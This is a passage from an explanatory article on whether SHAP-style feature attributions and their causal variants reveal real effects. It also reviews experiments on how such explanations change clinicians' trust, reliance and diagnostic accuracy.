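One remedy is to score each feature by its own association with the outcome, ignoring the others, as Haufe and colleagues in effect proposed. Breakfast would then get zero and BMI a positive score. But this misses features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe's example is an outcome equal to the product of two coin flips. If the sides are coded −1 and 1, neither coin predicts the outcome alone, although together they determine it. The printed example codes them 0 and 1, which doesn't work because a 1 on either coin raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2. Scoring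 features separately also doesn't remove confounding, so the discount in the renewal simulation would still look harmful.

### Do readers draw causal conclusions?

These errors matter more because some published research treats attributions as more than descriptions of a model. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, looked through more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. One claimed that SHAP revealed what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and that managers should plan their services accordingly. Another took its SHAP explanations as guidance on which smartphone features customers prefer.

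The 42% figure from Ragodos and colleagues covers any conclusion about how a feature relates to the outcome, such as which features matter most. Some of those conclusions were only about associations, so the figure isn't a count of causal claims. Advice to hotel managers is causal, because it assumes that changing the service will change guests' satisfaction. The survey covers business research, so it doesn't show how often medical papers do the same.

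Ragodos and colleagues also tested whether the scores at least recover associations correctly. They simulated data in which the outcome was a linear function of the features, then compared the explanations of accurate models with the true slopes. The scores often failed to match even the signs of the slopes, including when the features were independent. Much of this mismatch follows from SHAP's definition, since a feature with a positive slope gets a negative score when its value is below average. Dividing each score by the feature's distance from its average improved the match but did not make it reliable. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses that researchers then test by other means.

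According to Sarpong and Commey, applied papers have made three claims that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. The claims are that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that one feature matters more than another for "the underlying phenomenon". Only the third is about the world, and it is the one the renewal simulation contradicts. Sarpong and Commey do not name the papers, so readers can't check how the claims were worded or whether the surrounding text qualified them.

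There is also experimental evidence that explanations can change what people believe about causes. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, ranging from an advanced degree to an office plant and a rented penthouse. One group saw only the factors. A second group was also told that an AI system had used them to predict a salary below £30,000. A third group was told about the prediction and given an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

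Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well each factor went with a high salary, and whether they would recommend that Tom act on it to earn more. Those who saw explanations recommended acting on the factors more strongly than either of the other groups did. But their ratings of how well the factors predicted a high salary weren't reliably higher than those of people who saw only the AI's prediction (p = 0.36). The explanations seem to have changed people's views about what would raise Tom's salary, but not about what goes with a high one. Ratings for the degree and the job sector didn't change reliably, probably because people already thought these affect pay.

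A second experiment with 271 people found the same effect and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not causes. With the note, recommendations from people who saw explanations fell to about the same level as recommendations from people who saw only the prediction. A short warning beside a hospital's bar chart might therefore help, though its effect could differ when staff see it beside every alert for a year rather than once in an eight-minute study.

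These explanations were counterfactual, meaning they described a change that would have produced a different prediction. A sentence like "if Tom had owned a plant" suggests a cause in a way that a bar labelled +6 may not. The explanations also always pointed towards a higher salary, whereas a SHAP chart has bars in both directions. The participants were members of the public, whereas a doctor who knows that sepsis lowers blood pressure can check the chart against that knowledge. The experiments are good evidence that explaining a prediction can create causal beliefs, but they don't measure how strongly SHAP or LIME would do so in clinicians. The business papers are more direct evidence about attributions, since they were written by researchers using SHAP and LIME.

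### When a plot or a score does estimate an effect

Under some conditions, a predictive model does reveal causal effects. Zhao and Hastie found them by studying the partial dependence plot, an older tool that shows how a model's average output varies with one feature. To draw it, we set the feature to the same value x in every patient's record, average the model's outputs, and repeat for other values of x. If g is the model and X_C stands for all the other features, the height of the plot is

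E[g(x, X_C)].

This is the marginal average that SHAP uses when it keeps a single feature. It also has the same form as Pearl's back-door adjustment formula, which gives the average outcome if we set the feature to x in the whole population:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[g(x, X_C)], if g(x, x_C) = E[Y | X = x, X_C = x_C].

The kidney-stone comparison illustrates the formula. Open surgery looked worse overall only because doctors used it mainly for large stones. Suppose half of all patients have small stones. A model that has learned each procedure's success rates for small and large stones gives open surgery an average of (93.1 + 73.0)/2 = 83.1% and the less invasive procedure (86.7 + 68.8)/2 = 77.8%. The plot therefore reverses the misleading overall comparison. If stone size is the only confounder, the difference of about five points is the causal effect.

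The formula is valid only if the other features meet the back-door criterion. The feature of interest must not affect any of them, even indirectly. They must also block every back-door path, which begins with an arrow into the feature and connects it to the outcome, usually through a common cause. Stone size meets both conditions, because it influences the choice of procedure and the procedure doesn't affect how large the stone was beforehand.

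Most of the earlier examples fail one of these tests. In the renewal simulation, nothing blocks the path from discounts to renewal through the customer's unrecorded need for the product. Breakfast affects glucose and the catheter affects infection, and both glucose and infection are among the other features. A partial dependence plot for the catheter would be flat. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that these plots show natural direct effects on the model's output, in which every other feature keeps the value it had before the change. The catheter has no direct effect on sepsis, so the flat line is accurate, but a nurse deciding whether to insert a catheter needs to know the total effect.

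Advertising spending in the renewal simulation meets the back-door criterion, because both of its causes are among the other features and it affects none of them. Its scores were still wrong because the model used advertising as a summary of usage and upgrades instead of learning that advertising makes no difference once those are known. The adjustment formula requires the true average outcome for every combination of values, including rare ones such as heavy advertising to someone who hardly uses the product, and a model can forecast well without predicting those cases accurately.

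Adding more columns can sometimes create false effects. Dillon and colleagues suggest that, when in doubt, it is generally better to control for a feature than to leave it out, because failing to control tends to create effects that don't exist. The breakfast example is an exception, because breakfast has no association with diabetes until the model controls for glucose. The advice is reasonable for features that come before the one of interest, but not for consequences of the disease. Zhao and Hastie give a graph in which controlling for a single common cause is not enough, because that variable is also a collider on another path and controlling for it opens that path.

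Even when every condition holds, a SHAP score isn't itself the effect. If the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, the difference between two patients' marginal SHAP scores for a feature equals the difference between the corresponding heights on the plot. If the features interact, the two differences no longer match. In the ward's model, low blood pressure raises the plot by 35 points. Among patients with an infection, it raises the estimate by 50 points, but the SHAP scores for blood pressure differ by 42.5 points between those with low pressure and those without.

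Features that vary independently of everything else, as the economy did in the renewal simulation, best meet these conditions. Dillon and colleagues note that such features are uncommon unless the data come partly from an experiment. Without an experiment, the analyst has to defend a causal graph. Zhao and Hastie tried this with data on 506 areas of Boston, asking whether air pollution lowers house prices. They assumed that pollution doesn't affect the other recorded features, such as crime and distance to the city centre, and that those features block every back-door path. Their plots from three kinds of model suggested that prices barely respond to pollution until it reaches a high level, then drop. Zhao and Hastie could not tell whether pollution caused the drop or whether the most polluted areas had some other disadvantage missing from the data.

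## Can causal knowledge be built into the scores?

Shapley's rule can divide the payoff of any game, so someone who knows how the features affect one another can build that knowledge into the game. They can use it to set the order in which the features join, or to make the values v(S) depend on what happens when somebody changes the features in the world. Researchers have tried both since 2019. They have also given credit to the arrows of the causal graph, and replaced the model's prediction with the real outcome.

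### A season, a temperature and a prediction

*Causal Shapley Values* uses bicycle rentals as an example. Let X₁ measure how summery the season is and X₂ the temperature, both as differences from their yearly averages. Season affects temperature, and the model predicts rentals from temperature alone:

X₁ → X₂, with E[X₂ | x₁] = 0.5x₁ and f = 2x₂.

On this day, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, so the prediction is 6 above average. Based on the season alone, we would expect a temperature of 2, so the day is one degree warmer than normal for the time of year.

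Marginal SHAP changes the season entry in the program and leaves the temperature entry alone. The output doesn't change, so season scores 0 and temperature scores 6.

Causal Shapley values use the same formula with a different game:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The intervention now takes place in the world, so it also changes whatever the features in S cause. Setting the season to 4 raises the expected temperature to 2 and the prediction to 4. Setting the temperature to 3, with or without the season, gives a prediction of 6. If season is added first, it gets 4 and temperature gets the remaining 2. If temperature is added first, it gets all 6 and season gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives season a score of 2 and temperature a score of 4. The paper also divides each score into a direct and an indirect part, and here all of season's score is indirect.

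Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, instead keep only the orders in which known causes join before their effects. This leaves the order with season first and temperature second, which gives them scores of 4 and 2. The method uses the ordinary conditional average for v(S), so it doesn't intervene on anything. The user needs to know only part of the causal order, even just one pair of cause and effect.

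An engineer who wants to know which entries the model responds to should use the scores of 0 and 6. The asymmetric scores suit a planner, because 4 is what we would expect from the season and 2 is the effect of the unusual warmth. The causal scores of 2 and 4 are harder to explain, because they average over two orders, one of which sets the temperature before the season. *Causal Shapley Values* defends this averaging with a theory that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, but accepts that asymmetric scores may be better when events have a clear order in time. It didn't test either idea on users.

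The paper also compared the methods on real rental data from Washington, D.C. On two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each. Marginal SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both days, although 13 °C is mild for December and cool for early October. Asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to the season, while causal scores gave credit to both the season and the temperature.

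### The same data without the arrow

Now let X₁ be the temperature in the next town and X₂ the temperature here, where an unrecorded weather system drives both. The numbers can stay the same, including E[X₂ | x₁] = 0.5x₁. But heating the next town wouldn't warm this one, so E[X₂ | do(x₁)] = 0. The value of X₁ alone falls from 4 to 0, and the causal scores return to 0 and 6.

| Method | Scores if X₁ → X₂ | Scores with a hidden common cause | Question |
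|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 | Which entries does the model respond to? |
| Causal Shapley | 2 and 4 | 0 and 6 | How does the prediction change as we set the features in the world, averaged over the orders? |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 | What does an earlier feature lead us to expect, and what does a later one add? |

In the second case, there is no causal order to follow, so asymmetric scores use both orders and credit the next town with warmth it didn't cause. Causal scores avoid this, but they need more information from the user, who has to sort the features into groups by causal order and decide whether the correlations within each group come from hidden common causes or from the features affecting one another.

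Causal scores equal marginal scores if all the features are in one group and hidden causes explain every correlation, and they equal conditional scores if the features all affect one another. Anyone who reads ordinary SHAP scores as effects in the world is therefore assuming a causal structure, usually without having chosen it.

Even partial causal knowledge can change an explanation substantially. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. They specified only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other features, such as education, marital status and occupation. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, because it predicts several later features that the model uses. The asymmetric value doesn't measure the effect of sex on income, since the method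 still relies on associations.

Asymmetric scores can also change when the user adds an arrow that has no effect. For example, the exclusive-or function returns 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is on. Suppose the features are independent coin flips and the output is 1. Without an arrow between the features, each gets a score of 1/4. If the user adds an arrow from X₁ to X₂ with zero strength, the asymmetric scores become 0 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂, while the causal scores stay at 1/4 each. A user who is unsure whether a weak effect exists would be safer with causal scores.

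### Credit for arrows

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) argue in *Shapley Flow* that asymmetric and causal scores both lose information by giving each feature only one number. Asymmetric scores can give all the credit to a root cause, even if changing a later feature would also change the output. Causal scores split credit between a cause and its effects, so adding a column that a feature influences can make that feature look less important.

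Shapley Flow scores the arrows instead. Each arrow transmits either the baseline or the actual value of its source, and the method measures how the output changes as the arrows switch from baseline to actual values. This requires the complete causal graph and a way to calculate each feature from its causes. In the rental example, the arrow from season to temperature gets a score of 4 and the arrow from temperature to the prediction gets 6. The two scores are compatible because they describe successive stages of the same process.

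The remaining 2 must enter at temperature from a source other than the season. If the graph has no separate source for it, the requirement that scores add up forces the season's arrow to carry all 6. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise Shapley Flow for overlooking what a feature contributes independently of its causes. Their method, DAG-SHAP, also intervenes on single arrows but includes that contribution. They say it explains individual predictions and isn't meant to estimate effects in a population.

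### Scoring the real outcome

Even with a correct graph, all these methods explain the model's output. Setting a patient's blood pressure changes the sepsis model's output, so low pressure gets a positive causal Shapley score even though it is only a symptom.

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the model's output with the real outcome, Y:

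v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

The resulting do-Shapley values give blood pressure a score of zero, because changing it doesn't change whether the patient has sepsis. They split the credit between the catheter and the urinary infection. Of the scores discussed so far, these come closest to answering the doctor's question.

These values are also harder to obtain. A patient's illness can't be rerun the way a model can be run on an altered record, so each value has to come from the patient records and the graph. Jung and colleagues prove that this is possible if no feature shares hidden causes with a variable it directly affects. They illustrate the method with the subscription example and treat the customer's need for the product as a recorded feature. If that need were not recorded, the condition would fail for discounts.

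*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the check much faster. It proves that the values of all sets of features can be worked out if and only if the effect of each single feature can. With 30 features, this takes 30 checks instead of about a billion, but if the effect of even one feature, such as discounts, can't be worked out, the whole set of scores loses its guarantee.

Knowing the causal graph isn't enough if the records lack the relevant cases. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. The pneumonia records didn't meet this condition because no patient with asthma was treated at home.

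### Intervening on the context

Do-Shapley gives zero to everything that doesn't cause the outcome, so it is little use for explaining a diagnosis. In the breakfast example, glucose and breakfast both score zero, although glucose reveals the diabetes. Causal Shapley values have the opposite problem because they still give a large breakfast a negative score.

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley ("causal context Shapley") for such cases. To score a feature Xⱼ, it observes that feature and intervenes on the others in S, which form the context:

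E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The usual Shapley weights then average this difference over all sets S. Setting glucose from outside cuts the arrows to it from diabetes and breakfast, so doing this can't create a link between them. Breakfast scores zero and glucose keeps a positive score. Knowing about breakfast still helps interpret the glucose reading, but glucose gets the credit.

Scoring each feature alone would also give breakfast a zero, but it would give zero to both coins in the exclusive-or example, since neither predicts the output by itself. With cc-Shapley, setting one coin and observing the other moves the expected output from 1/2 to 0 or 1. When the output is 1, both coins correctly score 1/4.

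Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear models with eight features. They measured how the coefficient of one feature changed when they added a second feature as context. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it often changed the coefficient a lot, but intervening on it left the coefficient almost the same. A discovery algorithm found the causal graphs from the data. This algorithm needs linear relations and noise that isn't normally distributed, and the test models met both conditions.

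In the simulation where a high body mass index got a negative Shapley score, its cc-Shapley score was positive, in line with its true effect. Another test used real measurements of eight proteins to predict the level of one called PKA. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA. Its ordinary Shapley scores were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley scores were positive. This result is weaker evidence than the simulations because it shows only that cc-Shapley agrees with the simple association, not that the association reflects the true effect.

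The method removes collider bias but not confounding, because it only observes the feature it scores. In the example with the hidden weather system, if actual rentals equal 2X₂, cc-Shapley gives the next town's temperature a score of 2, even though changing that temperature wouldn't affect rentals. In the sepsis example, low blood pressure would also keep a positive score. A feature with a high cc-Shapley score therefore carries information about the outcome but may not cause it. The scores also don't generally add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Martin and Haufe assume a known graph with no hidden common causes.

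### Learning the graph from data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to do without a known graph. (Some papers use "Causal SHAP" for causal Shapley values, which are a different method.) Their method uses the PC algorithm, which starts by connecting every pair of variables. It removes a connection if the two variables are independent after accounting for some of the others, then uses colliders to work out the direction of some arrows. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each effect by regression.

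Causal SHAP then intervenes on the kept features and draws values for the others from the learned graph, much as causal Shapley values do. It multiplies each feature's score by that feature's share of the estimated total effects on the outcome, and rescales the results so they add up to the prediction minus the baseline. The strength of each effect therefore counts twice, once in the initial score and once in the multiplication. In the rental example, the scores would be 1.2 for season and 4.8 for temperature if the algorithms recovered the graph correctly.

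The rescaling can reverse the signs of the scores. Take f = x₁ + 4x₂ with independent features that average zero, and a record with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −0.5. The ordinary scores are 3 and −2, which add up to the prediction of 1. The shares of the total effect are 0.2 and 0.8, so the weighted scores are 0.6 and −1.6, with a sum of −1. To bring the sum back to 1, the method multiplies both by −1. As a result, x₁ gets a score of −0.6 although it raised the prediction, and x₂ gets +1.6 although it lowered it.

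Ng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated data sets. In one, smoking and stress increased both coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer, and coffee had no effect on that risk. The reference answer was the SHAP scores of smoking and stress with coffee left out.

| Feature | Reference | Causal SHAP | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
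| Coffee | – | 0 | 1.95 |

Causal SHAP came closest to the reference of the six methods tested. (Most of the errors labeled in the paper as root mean squared errors for this data set are sums of squared errors, but Causal SHAP is still the closest after they are corrected.) In the other simulation, diet and sleep affected heart disease through body mass index. Causal SHAP was again the closest overall, although it gave sleep a score of 2.24, compared with 3.64 in the reference.

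Kernel SHAP's score of 1.95 for coffee almost certainly means that the model responded to coffee, probably as a stand-in for smoking. Causal SHAP's score of zero is right about cancer, because coffee doesn't cause it, but someone checking the model couldn't tell from that score that the model uses coffee.

The tests on real medical data are less convincing. The researchers gave a model the features in order of importance and measured how well it predicted irritable bowel syndrome or colorectal cancer. Causal SHAP had the highest average AUC on both, but its leads (0.8594 to 0.8589 and 0.6271 to 0.6263) were far smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.02. The test also doesn't distinguish causes from other features that predict the disease.

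### What the graph has to come from

The rental example shows why causal discovery is difficult. Suppose we add actual rentals as an effect of temperature. If season affects temperature, season and rentals are independent once we know the temperature. The same is true if temperature affects season, or if a hidden cause affects both. The PC algorithm can't distinguish these three cases from such data, yet season and temperature get causal scores of 2 and 4 in the first case and 0 and 6 in the other two. We can use common sense to pick the first case for seasons, but not to pick the right case for two proteins or two blood tests.

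Discovery also relies on assumptions that can't be fully tested with the data. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, lists two common ones: that no hidden variable affects two recorded variables, and that no effects cancel out exactly. Karimi adds that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Causal SHAP assumes no hidden variables. That is hard to believe of hospital records, because doctors act on things they see but don't write down.

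A more cautious approach is to calculate the scores for several plausible graphs. Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, cites a study of COVID-19 and social disadvantage in the United States that considered three graphs. If a score changes sign from one graph to another, the data don't determine its sign. Agreement between the scores is reassuring only if one of the graphs is roughly right.

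### Does an explanation need a causal model?

Karimi thinks explanation methods keep disagreeing because researchers have neglected the standard for judging them, which is the true causal model of the system. He considers six kinds of question, from what generates the data to why a decision would have differed. He proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all six if there are no causal loops or unmeasured confounders, and that any other model gets at least one wrong.

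The second result follows almost directly from its premises. Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true model gives, and assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions. He replies that the result sets an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers can approach without reaching. This is a reasonable defence of the ideal, but it doesn't show that every question requires the whole causal model. For example, an engineer can run the program to find out whether the sepsis model uses the second blood pressure reading. Karimi also accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies.

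Answering a question about one action also takes much less than the full graph. To estimate the effect of catheters on sepsis, an analyst has to identify and adjust for the confounders, the factors that influence both catheter use and the risk of sepsis. The analyst doesn't need to know how heart rate affects blood pressure. A randomised trial doesn't even require a list of confounders. These lower requirements are a reason to estimate the effect directly, without attribution scores, as SHAP's own documentation did for advertising with double machine learning.

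The do-Shapley method itself supports this view. Jung and colleagues estimate effects with standard tools, including double machine learning, and then combine them into shares. Combining them can hide the effect a hospital wants to know. In the earlier example, a catheter raised the risk of sepsis from 5% to 9%, and an infection raised it to 24%. Suppose a quarter of patients have a catheter, so that the average risk is 6%. For a patient with both a catheter and an infection, the catheter adds 3 points if it is counted before the infection and nothing if it is counted after. Its do-Shapley score is the average of the two, 1.5 points, but inserting a catheter raises the risk by 4 points, and a manager who has the estimates should use that figure.

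Direct estimation is also vulnerable to hidden confounders, as the subscription discounts showed. But it keeps the assumptions tied to one effect, so a doctor who knows why colleagues insert catheters can challenge them. It seems the better method for choosing a treatment.

An average effect can't answer every causal question. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects all women. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Changing only her sex wouldn't have helped, because the bank would then have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. Changing only her credit wouldn't have helped either. Yet the reason was her sex, because the bank never looked at her credit.

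SHAP tends to divide the blame about equally between the two. Urbaniak and colleagues propose a method that varies one factor while holding some of the facts fixed, such as that Alice never failed a credit check. This method ranks her sex first, but it requires a full probabilistic causal model that can simulate what would have happened to her. The bank's rule is simple enough to write as such a model, but a hospital rarely knows a patient's illness in that much detail.

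## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

A hospital that shows an attribution next to a prediction usually hopes its staff will follow good predictions and reject bad ones. An explanation could help them do this even if it misdescribed the model, for instance by drawing a doctor's eye to the right part of an X-ray, while a perfectly faithful one could make no difference because nobody had time to read it. We can't tell whether an explanation improves decisions by analysing attribution scores, so researchers have run experiments with clinicians.

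### Trust, reliance, accuracy and caught errors

These experiments measure different outcomes, and people often mistake a result about one for a result about another. Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from reliance, the extent to which a model's output changes what a person does. Other studies measure the accuracy of the clinician's final decisions, or the share of the AI's errors that the clinician catches.

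Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no diagnoses and correctly diagnoses 90 of 100 patients. A doctor accepts 70 of the 90 correct diagnoses and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so she is correct for 76 patients. If explanations then persuade her to accept every diagnosis, she is correct for 90 patients but catches none of the AI's errors. She relies on the AI more and is more accurate, but she no longer adds anything to its diagnoses.

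Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. It is a particular problem for hospitals that rely on doctors to notice when the AI is wrong.

### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians resist bad predictions. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey. Each case in the survey gave the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

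All the clinicians first assessed two cases without AI, and 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. The table gives the change in accuracy from the cases without AI, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

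| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps marked the bones, whose density reveals a patient's age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions. Although the heat maps did reveal the shortcut in this case, the clinicians still followed the model. Most of their lost accuracy came from diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have.

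The study leaves open whether heat maps help against a biased model. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps might have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss. With the standard model, the gap of 1.5 points is also small compared with the uncertainty. There is strong evidence, though, that a biased model does serious damage even with a heat map. The study was an online survey, which differs from work on a ward, and specialists in reading X-rays might have responded differently.

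### Radiologists who improved but caught fewer errors

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result for heat maps. In one experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which contained at least one. All the radiologists saw a score from a neural network, and a randomly chosen group also saw the network's Grad-CAM heat map. In a similar experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects.

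Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on images with and without a lesion or defect.

| Outcome | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: score and heat map | Factory workers: score only | Factory workers: score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Lesions or defects found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
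| Correct AI outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The radiologists' balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points, although they found no more lesions. The whole gain came from the 43 X-rays without a lesion, where the average number of false alarms, calculated from the table, fell from about 14 to about 10. Fewer false alarms would spare some patients an unnecessary scan.

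The radiologists with heat maps also overruled fewer of the AI's errors. The network was wrong about only five images, so the difference is about a third of an image per radiologist. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it, and it may be due to chance. But it doesn't support their general conclusion that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That was true only of the factory workers. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) quotes the general conclusion as evidence that heat maps help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

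The radiologists' results resemble those of the imaginary doctor who learned to accept more of the AI's answers. The network was right about 45 of the 50 images, so following it more often improved their accuracy. At the rates in the table, heat maps would reduce the share of correct answers only if the network were wrong about more than 58% of the images. An experiment with a fairly accurate AI can therefore show a clear benefit from an explanation that doesn't help anyone find the AI's errors.

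In a study of brain scans, heat maps added almost no benefit beyond that of the AI prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heat map added. The last increase was not statistically significant, and since the heat maps came last, practice could account for some of it. The study was one of only eight (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

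### Drug doses in intensive care

Some medical decisions have no agreed right answer, so researchers can measure only how far advice changes them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 sepsis cases each on a computer. For each case, the doctor set the rates of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, the doctor saw the patient's data alone or with either the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestion and an explanation.

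The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted it by 85 ml. Both shifted the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Seeing other doctors' doses had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The AI influenced the doctors, but the explanation seemed to add nothing. The suggestion alone may have already persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion.

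The explanation was a list of five features, but neither LIME nor SHAP produced it. The system sorted patients into 750 groups and suggested a dose for each. It listed the features in which the patient was closest to the group's average. That list helps explain why the patient belongs to the group, but not why the group should get that dose. Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. An attribution that explained the dose itself might have had more influence, though that would be good only if the dose was right.

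On a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 1.97 on average and doctors in training at 2.22. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not set doses closer to the AI's explained suggestions. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that asking clinicians whether an explanation is useful is a doubtful way to test it.

### Ten clinicians, ten responses

An average can hide opposite effects on different people. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The participants saw 65 images three times, at least a day apart. The second time they also saw a model's estimate, and the third time they saw the estimate with an explanation.

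The model compares parts of the image with parts of its training images. To explain its output, it shows the matching training images and marks the similar regions with heat maps. These explanations are not attributions like those of LIME or SHAP.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations. The second drop was not statistically significant. Six of the ten clinicians did better with explanations and four did worse. The changes ranged from 7.1 days less error to 4.6 days more. The clinician whose error rose most wrote that it was "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded" the age. Another, whose error rose by 4.4 days, had lost interest in the algorithm and stopped looking at its predictions.

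Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Some of the variation may not come from the explanations. No comparison group repeated the second stage without them, so we don't know how much ten people's errors would have changed between sessions anyway.

Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by the "weight of advice". If p₁ is the clinician's first estimate, p₂ the later one and m the model's, it is

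(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − m).

A clinician who moves from 20 weeks to 23 after seeing a model estimate of 24 has moved three-quarters of the way toward the model's estimate, which is a weight of 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 when clinicians saw the estimates alone and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, which could also be due to chance. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39.

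The researchers also counted how often clinicians relied on the model appropriately, meaning that they moved towards its estimate when it was more accurate than their own unaided estimate and did not when it was less accurate. They did so for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, and the difference was again not significant. The measure is generous, because a clinician who is 30 days off and moves one day towards a perfect model estimate counts as relying on it appropriately.

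The clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to have larger reductions in error (r = −0.74), so these clinicians seemed to know whether the explanations helped them. With only ten people, though, the correlation is very uncertain. It doesn't contradict the result for the intensive-care doctors, because Nagendran's team compared ratings with how closely doctors followed the AI, whereas Nicolson's team compared them with changes in accuracy.

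### What clinicians think of SHAP charts

Several studies have shown clinicians SHAP charts and asked for their opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read heartbeat reports that combined SHAP scores with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey did not test whether the reports improved their diagnoses or helped them reject wrong ones.

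Professionals in cardiovascular medicine also liked SHAP in the interviews described in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. Many said the charts matched their clinical experience. One was reassured to see NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, at the top of the list because they would have guessed it. Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Most found the charts intuitive after a brief explanation, but a person can read the bars easily and still mistake them for the effects of changing the features.

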